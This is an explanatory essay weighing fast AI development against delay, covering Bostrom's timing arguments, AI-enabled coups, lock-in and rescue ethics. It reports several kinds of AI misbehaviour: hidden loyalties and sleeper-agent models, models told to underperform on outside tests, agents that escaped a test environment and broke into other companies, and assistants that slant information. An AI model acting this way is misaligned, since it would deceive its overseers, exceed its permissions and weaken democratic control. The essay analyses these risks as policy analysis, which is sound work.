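# Whether to accept the risks of fast AI development or delay until institutions are ready

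## What the choice between speed and delay involves

Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people across most intellectual work. After that, they aim to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. Many of those who warn about the technology also expect it to do enormous good, and much of the disagreement is about timing. If superintelligence comes soon, people who would otherwise die may live to benefit from it. But it would also come before laws, courts and regulators have adapted to a technology that could give a very small group lasting control of a country. With delay, meaning any later arrival of advanced AI, more people die waiting, but institutions may have time to catch up.

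The main hope is medical. Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He gives his father's death from a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later as a personal reason for urgency. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, hopes for more, including therapies that restore old people to youthful health and advice from AI on how to avoid wars and counter new bioweapons.

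One fear is power concentration, in which a small group gains control over political, economic or military decisions that others can no longer check or reverse. One way this could happen is through an AI-enabled coup, an illegitimate seizure of power in which AI systems do work that once needed many human supporters. Today a president who wants to stay in office illegally needs soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and the attempt fails if enough of them refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by the research group Forethought, argues that leaders could replace those people with AI systems loyal to them alone. The head of an AI project could also build secret loyalties into systems that others then rely on. Forethought thinks that a single person could stage such a coup, even in an established democracy. The result could be lock-in, a political or social order so secure that later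 generations cannot change it.

Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should prefer an early date because they have less to lose, and the old and sick also have less time to wait. The young and comfortable can wait for the risks to fall. Investors also have a stake in speed. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, an Axios news report from the summer of 2026, tied roughly 40 percent of the US stock market to expectations about AI. If superintelligence arrives under weak checks, whoever controls the systems will gain, and the young and the unborn will live with the consequences longest.

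Bostrom counts the poor among those who gain from speed, but they gain only if the benefits reach them. His paper leaves aside whether leading countries and successful developers would take a larger share of them. A ruling group that no longer needs poor people as workers, soldiers or voters may have little reason to share anything with them.

### The options

One option is to continue at full speed. Companies build and release more capable systems as fast as money, chips and talent allow, and institutions adapt as they go. One argument for this is that people die during any delay. Another, which Bostrom includes in a list of ways a pause could backfire, is that living with weaker AI systems gives a society a chance to adapt before stronger ones arrive, and a sudden jump after a long halt would remove that chance.

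Another option is to build AGI quickly and then pause before wide deployment, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Until AGI exists, safety researchers can work only on its weaker predecessors. Once they have the system, they can probe it, run it under constraints and use its abilities to speed up their own work. A month of waiting at that stage therefore improves safety more than a month before AGI exists, or a month several years later when researchers have solved the easier problems. In Bostrom's models, the best choice is often a pause of months or a few years.

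That reasoning is about technical safety, and it applies poorly to power concentration. During the pause, a few people would have sole use of a system well ahead of everyone else's. Engineers can learn a great deal from a finished system in a few months, but a legislature may not have heard of it, and even a well-informed one may need years to pass a law and staff a regulator.

The remaining option is to delay development until institutions pass stated tests. This could be a slowdown, which reduces the pace of development, or a pause, which stops specified work for a limited time. The tests would measure institutional readiness, meaning the ability of laws, courts, regulators, legislatures and company oversight to detect and stop misuse of advanced AI. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful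 technologies. It contains an early list of what readiness might require: regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, independent audits, legal liability for harm, and institutions able to cope with the disruption that AI could bring to democracy.

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a shorter statement with explicit tests. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it. Both tests could be met before anyone had decided who would control the superintelligence. Any version of this option also needs someone to judge when institutions are ready. Bostrom worries that a moratorium presented as brief could become permanent.

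### What people are disagreeing about

People who argue over speed and delay are often answering different questions, and an answer to one does not settle the others. Some ask which course has the better expected outcome. Others ask which course anyone has the right to impose on other people, or what a company or country may do when its rivals will not stop.

Comparing the expected outcomes of speed and delay means weighing each possible result by its probability. That requires estimates of how dangerous a launch would be today, how quickly the danger would fall with waiting, and how much people would lose in the meantime. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to the common comparison of building AI to a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the chance depends on how developers build the systems and how societies govern them. If he is right,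 neither speed nor delay has a single known chance of disaster, and a slow decade that governments waste could end as badly as a fast one.

Perhaps nobody has the right to choose between speed and delay for everyone else, even if they choose the option with the better expected outcome. A surgeon who is sure that an operation would help still needs the patient's consent, and most of the people whom superintelligence would affect have had no say. The 2023 open letter states that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but objects to giving so much power to the head of the company that is winning it.

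Part of this complaint concerns what political philosophers call domination, which means being subject to another's unchecked power, even if the holder uses it kindly. A benevolent ruler with superintelligence would therefore still wrong the people they rule. Delay raises a problem of consent too, because a government that holds back AI decides on behalf of dying patients who might gladly have taken the risk.

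*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of companies working on the most advanced AI, describes intense competitive pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by continuing, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if all held back. A company that slows alone loses ground without making the world much safer, because its rivals continue. The leader could use some of its lead to take extra precautions, but Bostrom puts current leads at a few months.

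Amodei also argues that development should continue so that authoritarian states do not build powerful AI first. If that argument is sound, it may excuse a company or country that keeps going, but it does not show that the race as a whole is worthwhile. A company that relies on the argument arguably also has some obligation to help bring about an agreement that would let it slow down.

### Whose lives count

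Much of the dispute over expected outcomes comes from disagreement about whose interests to count. In a hypothetical village of 100 people, each resident will live another 40 years. The village owns a machine that can make a medicine, and anyone who takes it will live another 100 years. If the residents start the machine today, there is a 10 percent chance that it kills everyone. If they wait 50 years, engineers can cut the risk to 1 percent, but everyone now alive will be dead. If the village survives, another 10,000 people will be born in later centuries.

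On the person-affecting view, the value of an outcome depends on how it affects people who exist now. The residents should therefore start the machine, since each can then expect 90 more years (a 90 percent chance of 100) instead of 40. Given the same facts about the machine, the impersonal view favours waiting, because it judges outcomes by total value, including the lives of people who may come to exist. Starting today gains the living residents 5,000 years in total, but it lowers the expected number of later residents from 9,900 to 9,000, and 900 whole lives contain far more than 5,000 years.

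### Power concentration, misaligned takeover and extinction

Suppose the 10 percent chance is instead that the family operating the machine uses it to rule the village for good. Nobody dies, and the family may well share the medicine. Counted in years of life, starting today then looks better than before, at 100 expected years each instead of 90. Yet many people would find this risk harder to accept than that figure implies, because the residents would lose their say in how they live, which a count of years doesn't measure. On the impersonal view, the loss is larger still, because all the later residents would live under the family's heirs.

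In a misaligned takeover, by contrast, AI systems gain control against their developers' intentions. This could lead to human extinction, but it might not. Bostrom also separates the two. In his 2026 calculations, disaster means human extinction caused by AI, and he notes that a misaligned superintelligence might leave many people alive. He calculated a tolerable level of risk for extinction, so that number can't be assumed to apply to a coup.

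A measure that reduces one risk may not reduce another. Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend, which reduces the risk of misaligned takeover. By itself it does not protect against a coup, because someone trying to seize power would want obedient systems. A strict global ban on AI development might lower the risk of extinction while giving great power to whoever enforces it. One danger can also increase another. If someone gives AI systems command of an army in order to seize power, few people will be left in the army to notice if the systems begin to pursue their own goals.

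### From 2003 to late 2026

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, pointed out that every delay in technological development means that some people who could have lived good lives never exist. He concluded that someone who wants to maximise total well-being should still put safety far ahead of speed, because a catastrophe could destroy the whole future, while a delay loses only a little of it. He defined existential risk to include any outcome that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, so on the impersonal view a sufficiently bad lock-in belongs in the same category as extinction. He added that a person-affecting utilitarian must balance safety against speed, because people alive now need the technology within their own lifetimes. His 2026 paper takes up this person-affecting argument.

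In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people had signed by September, according to the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). The companies did not pause. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense at the time because the models were too weak to act coherently in the world. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. That objection has some force for technical research but much less for institutions, because governments could have set up regulators, audits and liability rules without waiting for a more capable model.

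By 2026 people inside the AI industry were calling for slower development or for the means to slow it. On June 4 Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to call for a globally coordinated way to pause development, according to Axios. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies. *Pacing the Frontier* appeared a week later, and Alina Maria Stan (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The signatories asked the US government to help develop the tools for a slowdown, a more limited request than a slowdown itself. Amodei went further in September and called for slower progress, though in November he still rejected a pause. He said he had changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and because the escaped agents had shown what a misaligned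 system might do. Both reasons concern control over AI, and neither is much evidence about whether slower progress would restrain the people who own it.

Very fast AI progress prompted these calls. The evaluation organisation METR rates AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long human testers need. On METR's original chart, that length doubled every four months. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the chart with longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In the AI Futures Project's forecast *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expected AI in 2027 that a company would rather have than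 a team of the world's best human researchers. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both predictions assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown.

The measured trend is more certain than the forecast. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, although the task lengths were less certain. Progress was also uneven. According to Newsroom America, AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful.

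The forecast relies most on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took that assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research. He was less sure about takeoff, the period in which AI's research ability goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, governments that want a pause before deployment or tests of readiness have about a year to prepare them.

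## How fast AI development could concentrate power

If AI research speeds up as sharply as the AI Futures Project expects, whoever controls the leading systems could pull far ahead of everyone else within months. In an April 2025 Forethought report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined what such a person could do with that advantage.

Nobody has yet staged an AI-enabled coup, so the three researchers reason from causes. They ask which of today's obstacles to a coup would remain if AI systems could outperform top human experts at weapons design, cyberattack, persuasion and political strategy, and could control robots as well as computers. Their argument does not depend on a single company leading AI development, and it applies to both democracies and dictatorships.

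Soldiers and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Mature democracies rarely see an attempt, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Davidson told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that military coups have been common when people could get away with them. This record is good evidence that people who seize power need the cooperation of many others. The argument that fast AI development could concentrate power depends on AI removing that need, and the record provides no evidence that it will.

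### Why rulers would need fewer people

If loyal AI systems replaced soldiers, officials and workers, those people could no longer refuse orders, leak plans or go on strike. Cheap AI officials would also let a government use legal powers that it now lacks the staff to use, including against its opponents. Past dictators had to keep their generals and allies content after a coup, but a ruler with an AI workforce could dismiss even them.

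Such a workforce could come about without anyone planning a coup. In one of the report's scenarios, a company replaces its senior engineers with AI that follows any legal instruction. Some staff want the AI to have ethical limits too, but managers object that these would hurt productivity. In another, an army facing a powerful rival rushes to buy robot soldiers. The makers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which takes priority when they conflict. Better rules would be hard to write because leaders do have legitimate authority. In a constitutional crisis, a court and a president may disagree about what the law requires, and the designers would have to decide in advance whose interpretation the robots should follow.

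Armies usually adopt new technology slowly. This may be a safeguard, but Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that slow adoption made her more worried, because an army with little practice at vetting AI might suddenly have to adopt it quickly. A coup would not need a fully automated army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the rest of the army believed the coup had already succeeded.

A leader who openly demands personal obedience from an army's machines gives other people a chance to object. A hidden loyalty would remove that chance, because an AI system that has one works normally until its secret master gives an order.

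The chief executive of a leading AI company is the person best placed to build a hidden loyalty into AI systems. The executive could first replace the company's engineers with obedient AI systems, then order those systems to build the loyalty into the next generation of AI, which would build it into the generation after that. Eventually the company's AI would design military systems and build the loyalty into them as well. Today a plot like this would need skilled engineers, any of whom could report it. If AI did the work, the chief executive might need no human accomplices. Officers and officials would unknowingly help by buying and using the systems.

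Some experiments support this. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", AI models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. But when the report appeared, the deception developers could train into a model was crude and easy to discover. The experiments are also far from showing that a hidden loyalty could survive several generations of redesign and a military inspection. Detection methods should improve too, but the report warns that auditors may have weaker AI than the company they inspect, or too little access to its training data.

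AI systems with open or secret loyalties are most dangerous once governments and militaries have given them important work. A small group might not have to wait for that if it had sole access to the most capable AI. The number of leading developers could shrink as costs rise, or a government could merge them for security reasons. Access could also narrow within each developer. Staff use the strongest models partly because their research requires it, but once AI does the research, executives could keep the best models for themselves. They could also hide a model's capabilities by instructing it to do badly on outside tests.

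With that kind of access, a group might hack an army's robots or secretly build a force of its own. A private army normally takes many people and a long time to assemble, so somebody notices. Davidson and his colleagues expect that a single AI project could do more of the thinking behind new weapons in months than the rest of the world does in a decade, and that robots could then build them. Secretly building a force is the least convincing of their routes, because the factories would need land, power and materials, and other people could see them. Hacking has become more plausible since OpenAI's escaped agents broke into other companies, though armies presumably guard their weapons better than those companies guarded their systems.

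AI could help someone stage a coup without new weapons. Coups often succeed because they seem inevitable. If most officers take advice from the same AI system, a plotter who controls it could use it to tell them all at once that the coup already has the army's support.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) similarly warns of "snap coups" by whoever controls superintelligence, but it draws on the Forethought report, so it adds little independent support.

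### Concentration without a coup

Hadshar thinks a country could also lose its democracy without anyone seizing power. In her 80,000 Hours interview she imagined a United States that still holds elections, but where small groups within the parties use AI to help choose the candidates, and the AI favours those who suit the technology companies that run it. Nobody has a job, so voters back whoever promises the best handouts, and they go along with the system because they are getting richer. A few oligarchs decide the country's foreign policy and where its investment goes.

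AI could concentrate power partly because it would make it easier to turn money into power. A billionaire today cannot buy unlimited work, because suitable people are scarce, some refuse the job, and organisations become inefficient beyond a certain size. With AI, more money buys more computing power and therefore more AI workers, which can earn more money. Income is less concentrated today than headlines about billionaires suggest. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025) reports that no country earns more than a quarter of world income and no company earns as much as 1 percent.

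Other experts share some of these concerns. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' opinions, feared that established companies would use their control of computing power and distribution to squeeze out new ones. But the study treats centralised power and unfair sharing of benefits as a single risk, so an expert who worries about it may be thinking of inequality rather than of anyone taking control of a government.

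Hadshar argues that the central change would be most people losing their bargaining power. Workers can strike, and governments need the taxes they pay. If AI did all the work, a government could fund itself from the AI industry and neglect its citizens, as some oil states do. Norway has oil and a healthy democracy, perhaps because its institutions were strong before the oil money arrived. But Hadshar puts oil at roughly 30 percent of Norway's revenue, compared with 70 percent in the Gulf states and 90 percent in Equatorial Guinea. AI might eventually supply nearly all of a country's revenue, and there are too few oil states to tell whether strong institutions would survive that.

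Wiblin, introducing an interview with the computer scientist David Duvenaud, notes that liberal democracy emerged only around the time of the Industrial Revolution, and doubts that this was a coincidence. If people won the vote because the economy depended on their work, they might lose it once that work is no longer needed. Yet pensioners and the unemployed vote in every rich democracy, so economic usefulness cannot be the only protection for political rights. Hadshar accepts this point but does not want to rely on it, because beliefs about who deserves a vote could change quickly once AI produces much of what people read. She also suggests that if robots lag behind office software, manual workers could become more valuable for a while and use that period to demand lasting protections.

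People can only resist a loss of power if they notice it. Events may move too fast for people to follow, and powerful organisations may have far better analysis than everyone else. Many people may also come to rely for information on AI assistants that subtly favour the companies that built them. This is the most speculative part of Hadshar's account. Her interviewer cited research, by Hugo Mercier among others, which found that most people still rely on mainstream news and are harder to mislead than many assume. AI could also make fact-checking much cheaper. Hadshar is more concerned about journalists and judges, who may have to depend on AI to keep up, than about the general public.

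### What speed changes

Speed matters most when a plot depends on one group being far ahead. Suppose two companies are three months apart, and the leader makes its research ten times faster by automating it. The follower reaches the same point three months later. By then the leader has made progress that would have taken 30 months at the old pace. The follower then speeds up too, but for some time its systems remain years behind the leader's. During that time, outside auditors would struggle to check the leader's systems, and an army might have only one serious supplier.

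A fast takeoff also leaves less time to respond. Forethought recommends audits for hidden loyalties, several independent suppliers of military AI, and a rule that no single person may direct enough military AI to stage a coup. These precautions must be in place before AI can substantially help someone plotting to seize power. A determined leader could remove some of them, but Forethought's researchers think that many people would seize power only if it were easy, and that early work on these precautions could make the risk very low. Fast progress might also bring skills in hacking, persuasion and weapons design at about the same time, with few minor abuses beforehand to serve as a warning.

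Much of the danger would remain if the same technology arrived slowly. A president could fill an army with machines personally loyal to the president even if a dozen equally capable companies supplied them. This would require weak courts and legislatures, and companies that did not jointly refuse, but no company would need a large lead. The executives of several evenly matched companies could also end up ruling jointly. Workers would lose their bargaining power whether AI replaced them in two years or twenty. Hadshar suspects that damage to public understanding may matter more if AI develops slowly, because the damage would have time to build up. She would have more trust in existing institutions to cope if change continued at its usual pace, but she does not expect it to.

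Delaying the start of an AI takeoff is different from slowing it down. If governments postponed AGI by five years and the takeoff then lasted six months, the leader could still pull far ahead, although legislators would have had five more years to prepare. A takeoff spread over five years might keep rivals closer together even if it began tomorrow. The danger of a large lead is therefore a stronger reason to slow the takeoff than to postpone it, unless governments use the extra years to write and enforce precautions.

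### Why such rule might last

Earlier tyrannies fell for reasons that AI might remove. Other countries conquered Nazi Germany, and the Soviet Union had to compete with rivals whose system visibly worked better. Very rapid AI progress could make one country so dominant that whoever seized power there would rule the whole world, with no rival left to defeat or outperform them. Hadshar suggests that if several powers survived, they might use AI to enforce a permanent division of the world among themselves. People living under these rulers could do little, because a ruler whose army and economy run on AI has no reason to fear a revolt or a strike.

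Dictators die, and their successors often change course. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes two ways AI could prevent such changes. A government could put AGI in charge of enforcing a constitution and interpreting it as its drafters would have. Or the rulers could be digital minds, which do not age and could move from one machine to the next with their values intact. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that events of this kind are fairly likely within our lifetimes and that their effects could last for an extremely long time.

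All of this assumes that the AI systems stay loyal and that the coup does not become a takeover by misaligned AI. Even loyal systems would have to apply old instructions to situations nobody foresaw, and a ruler who lived for centuries might change their mind.

The case for preventing one power from dominating Earth does not depend on its rule being permanent. Hadshar thinks even ten years of such rule would be bad enough to be worth avoiding, and is sceptical of claims that anything will last forever. The blog post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* goes further, arguing that a power dominating Earth would still have to compete with alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. That is a fair objection to the word "forever", but it would not help people who lived before then.

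### How bad rule by a few would be

The harm from lock-in would depend partly on how well the rulers governed, and the people who seize power are not a random sample of humanity. Davidson suspects, in Forethought's rough research note *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), that they are more likely than others to have "dark triad" traits, meaning narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. Some might hurt people out of revenge or sadism. Selection for these traits could be weaker in an AI-enabled coup, which might reward technical foresight more than intrigue. A fairly ordinary executive who happened to control the right system might also get the chance to seize power.

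Power may also make people worse after they gain it. Most people behave decently partly because they need others, who reward good conduct and punish bad. A ruler who needs nobody escapes that pressure, and also hears less criticism as people grow afraid to speak. King Leopold II was a constitutional monarch in Belgium, but in the Congo, where he answered to almost no one, his agents used forced labour and terror to collect rubber.

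Sceptics can reply that Leopold II brutalised the Congolese because he wanted rubber. Much of the cruelty of past rulers came from greed or fear of losing power, and a secure ruler with superintelligence would have less cause for either. Davidson agrees that such a person might behave better once firmly in charge. They could be generous while giving up almost nothing, and an honest AI adviser could prevent the kind of famine that dictators have caused by believing false reports. But the ruler would choose the adviser, and rulers have often preferred flattery. Abundance also would not restrain a ruler who wanted to impose a religion or be worshipped.

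Lock-in would be dangerous even if most of the people who might seize power would govern well. If nine in ten would, there would still be a one in ten chance of bad rule with no remedy, whereas voters who elect a bad leader can remove them a few years later.

Having fewer rulers also narrows the range of moral outlooks among the people who shape the future. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* describes costs and benefits of a wider range. One benefit is moral trade, in which people with different values each give way on what matters less to them. A sole ruler with mistaken values has nobody to bargain with and need not listen to arguments.

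Rule by a few people might still be better than a takeover by misaligned AI, though Davidson leans towards thinking it would be worse, because developers train AI to be kind and honest, while evolution often rewarded selfishness. He is unsure, since an AI system that seized power would be one whose training had at least partly failed. Others fear wide distribution of AI more than concentration. If millions of people owned AI that could invent new weapons, a single vicious owner might be enough to cause a catastrophe. But even if rule by a few is better than either of these outcomes, it may not be acceptable. The more relevant comparison is with a future in which elected governments keep control, and none of these arguments gives a reason to prefer a small ruling group to that.

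### What would raise or lower confidence

Concentrated power is not a catastrophe in itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that an account of permanent disempowerment has to explain how a group's influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. The Forethought report comes closest to such an explanation for armies, because it identifies the people whose refusal to take part now prevents coups and the machines that could replace them. The explanation is weaker for wealth, because governments might have years to tax AI companies or break them up, and Hadshar herself expects some redistribution.

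Most of the research also comes from one organization, Forethought, where Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill all work. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

Researchers can test some of the doubtful steps before anyone attempts a coup. One team could plant a hidden loyalty in a model and challenge another to find it using only the access a real auditor would have. If auditors kept failing, secret loyalties would be a much more credible threat. If they succeeded even with weaker AI than the developer's, the threat would look smaller. Testers could also give military AI an unlawful order from a simulated head of state and see whether it refuses.

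The way the industry develops will also provide evidence. The danger from exclusive access grows if one developer pulls years ahead, or if executives begin to keep the best models from their own staff. It shrinks if several developers have similarly capable systems and give legislators and auditors access to them. Evidence about lost bargaining power will take longer to arrive. If AI companies come to supply most of a democracy's revenue, and its courts and voters can still remove a government, we will have much more reason to think that other countries can stay democratic on AI revenue, as Norway has with oil.

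## Arguments from rescue and from risky surgery

Rule by a small group would be a serious harm, but people accept serious risks when lives depend on it. Surgeons operate on patients who may die on the table, and firefighters enter burning houses. Defenders of fast AI development can appeal to cases like these. Their rescue argument holds that people may take a risk when nobody can save those already in peril without it. It has five steps:

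1. Very large numbers of living people are in mortal peril from disease and ageing.
2. Advanced AI could save many of them.
3. Delay lets people die whom earlier AI would have saved.
4. When only a risky act can save people in mortal peril, others may take a substantial risk to save them, and perhaps must.
5. Developers therefore may, and perhaps must, press on with advanced AI despite a substantial risk.

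The argument's strength comes mostly from the death toll Bostrom cites. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, or about 62 million a year. Bostrom writes that his analysis supports no particular policy on its own.

Speeding up AI development today would not save anyone who dies today. The people who would die because of a delay are those who die between the date when AI-designed treatments would have arrived and the later date when they do. The 170,000 daily deaths also include accident victims and people whom existing medicine could have saved if they had been able to get it. So a year's delay could lead to at most roughly 62 million deaths, and probably fewer.

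Readers of LessWrong, an online forum where many people worry about AI risk, argued under Bostrom's post about whether delay harms these patients. One said that slower medical progress is a forgone benefit, not a harm. Another answered that someone who stops an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head harms the patient, and that a government does the same when it forces AI companies to stop. The reply was that a closer comparison is forcing a scientist to retire, which wrongs the scientist but not the patients, who have no claim on a discovery that nobody has made. AI companies today look more like the scientist, since the treatments don't exist yet. This affects who deserves blame, but the patients die whether or not the delay wrongs them, and a government considering delay has to count those deaths.

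### The drowning child and the cabin

The strongest support for a duty to rescue comes from Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), written while nine million refugees from East Bengal lacked food and shelter. Someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, even though it will muddy their clothes. Singer argues that neither distance nor the presence of other people who could help changes this duty. If he is right, an AI company can't excuse itself because the dying are strangers or because other companies could save them.

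But Singer's duty applies only if the rescuer can prevent the harm "without thereby sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance". He explains that a rescuer must not cause something comparably bad or do something wrong in itself. Muddy clothes are obviously an acceptable sacrifice, but a serious chance of permanent rule by a few people is not, so a defender of speed must first show with a separate argument that the chance is small enough or the rule mild enough.

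He also accepts that what each person must give depends on what others give. Once a relief fund has enough money, nobody has a duty to add more. By the same reasoning, a company whose rivals would deliver the same cures six months later saves only the people who would die in those six months.

Permission to take risks that fall on others needs a different argument. Feinberg (1977), in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, imagines a backpacker caught in a blizzard in the high mountains. The hiker smashes a window of a locked cabin and shelters inside for three days, eating the owner's food and burning the furniture to keep warm. Feinberg thinks the hiker is plainly justified but has still infringed the owner's rights. He borrows the philosopher Judith Thomson's distinction between infringing a right, which is acting against it, and violating it, which is doing so wrongly.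 The hiker owes compensation, and Feinberg takes this as evidence that the owner kept the right throughout, since there would be nothing to compensate if the hiker had infringed no right.

Feinberg extends this reasoning from property, which is easy to replace, to killing. In his example, an attacker drives a tank with a child tied to the front. The intended victim has nowhere to hide and fires an anti-tank gun, which kills both the attacker and the child. Feinberg thinks self-defence presumably justifies the shot, although it infringes the child's right to life and leaves the shooter with a strong obligation to her parents. On this view, an emergency can justify even terrible harm to an innocent person. But the danger in the example is seconds away, and the victim has no other way to survive.

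### What makes a risky rescue acceptable

The permission in these cases depends on five conditions. The peril must be real and imminent, so a hiker who broke into the cabin on a sunny day because storms are common in the mountains would have no excuse. The break-in must have a good chance of saving the hiker. There must be no safer means, so if an unlocked public hut stood next door, the hiker should have used it. The harm must be in proportion, which is Singer's limit again. Finally, the rescue must end. When the storm passes, the hiker leaves, and the owner gets the cabin back along with compensation.

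Canadian criminal law sets similar conditions for the defence of necessity, which can clear someone who broke the law in an emergency. A decision of the Nova Scotia Courts limits the defence to people avoiding a direct and imminent peril who had no reasonable legal alternative. *Necessity and Death*, an article in the *Alberta Law Review*, adds that the harm they inflict must not be disproportionate to the harm they avoid. It also explains that Canada's Supreme Court treats necessity as an excuse, meaning that the court forgives people who had no real choice without holding that they did the right thing.

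An ambulance speeding through a crowded street meets all five conditions. The patient is having a heart attack and will probably die within the hour. The hospital can treat heart attacks, but the crew can't do so in the ambulance. The driver slightly raises the chance of hitting a pedestrian to avoid a probable death. When the ambulance arrives, the driver turns off the siren and obeys the traffic lights again.

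### Whether ageing is an emergency

If the passenger instead had a disease that would kill them in about 40 years, nobody would let the driver run red lights. Bostrom estimates that the average living person also has roughly 40 years left, whereas the heart patient in his surgery analogy has only months.

The comparison as it stands is unfair to Bostrom, because the average obscures the people who are dying now. A better version puts all of humanity in the ambulance, with about 118 passengers dying every minute. Ageing is a constant condition for the population, so no minute is more urgent than any other, but it is still an emergency for the people who will die next.

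Some people doubt that death in old age is the kind of peril that calls for a rescue. Bostrom discusses the "full cup" view, on which dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond that adds little. He answers that old age has limited appeal today because it brings illness, loneliness and pain, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would have given up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people want to stay alive, but weaker evidence about how much anyone would value several extra centuries.

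The deaths are just as bad when the peril is constant, but a constant peril changes which steps a rescuer may skip. The hiker may break the window without asking because there is no time to find the owner. When a peril has lasted throughout human history and will last for decades more, there is time to pass a law or set up a regulator. People will die in the meantime, so legislators should hurry. A company that plans its investments years ahead also can't easily claim that it had no real choice.

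### Whether there is a safer means

Now suppose a paramedic can save eight in ten passengers while the ambulance is still parked. The fast drive might still be worthwhile, but only the chance of saving the other two can justify its risks.

The paramedic corresponds to narrower medical AI, which can do work such as designing drugs but can't plan a war or run a government. A system that only designs drugs would be of little use to someone planning the kind of coup Forethought describes. It could still be dangerous, since Bostrom notes that specialised systems could help people make new bioweapons.

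He accepts that a medical breakthrough without full AGI, which could come from specialised AI or ordinary medical research, would greatly change the calculation. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because they would face a smaller risk of death over those 50 years than they now face over ten.

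But Bostrom doubts that it will come quickly, because new treatments must pass long clinical trials and then take years to supply to billions of people. This doubt is reasonable, but it also applies to treatments designed by superintelligence, yet his models assume that death rates fall as soon as a launch succeeds. Better AI could probably shorten the trials, though some of the time is spent waiting to see how a drug affects people over several years.

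In reply to Bostrom's post, the LessWrong user quetzal_rainbow proposed cryonics as another alternative, meaning the preservation of people at death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. The argument for gambling on superintelligence works equally well for cryonics, and if cryonics failed, only people who were already dying would die. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would make a later launch better for people alive today. But he pointed out that almost nobody signs up for cryonics, even though he thinks there is a decent chance that existing methods work. Longevity treatments would be easier to spread, but research on them has been slow. He hopes that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, and he counts this as another reason for any pause to come late.

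Another reader complained that the paper models many rates of progress in AI safety but never estimates how likely a medical breakthrough is without superintelligence. A defender pointed out that Bostrom calculates what would follow from such a breakthrough. Both points are correct, but the missing estimate matters more. Bostrom replied with some remarks but admitted that they included no numbers. Without an estimate, nobody can say how many of the 170,000 daily deaths only superintelligence could prevent, and those are the only deaths that can justify its additional risks.

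Narrow systems may be a poor substitute for general ones in medical research, which involves reading, planning and running experiments. An AI that can do all of that may be close to a general one. Governments could test this by funding narrow medical AI heavily now, which would save lives whether or not they also slowed the development of general systems.

### Whether the treatment would reach the patients

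The case for speed is weaker if few people would get the treatments, just as an ambulance driver has less reason to speed if the hospital turns most patients away. One reader of Bostrom's post asked why its calculations give everyone a longer life, when the rich might keep the treatments for themselves or some countries might not get them. The reader imagined that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires received the 1,400-year lives in Bostrom's simplest model. The average gain across eight billion people would then be less than five hours.

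The example is extreme. Copying a drug usually costs far less than discovering it, and AI could lower production costs further. Elected governments also face pressure to pay for treatments that voters want. Even so, Bostrom says in the forum discussion that expensive longevity treatments would be unlikely to have a large effect worldwide.

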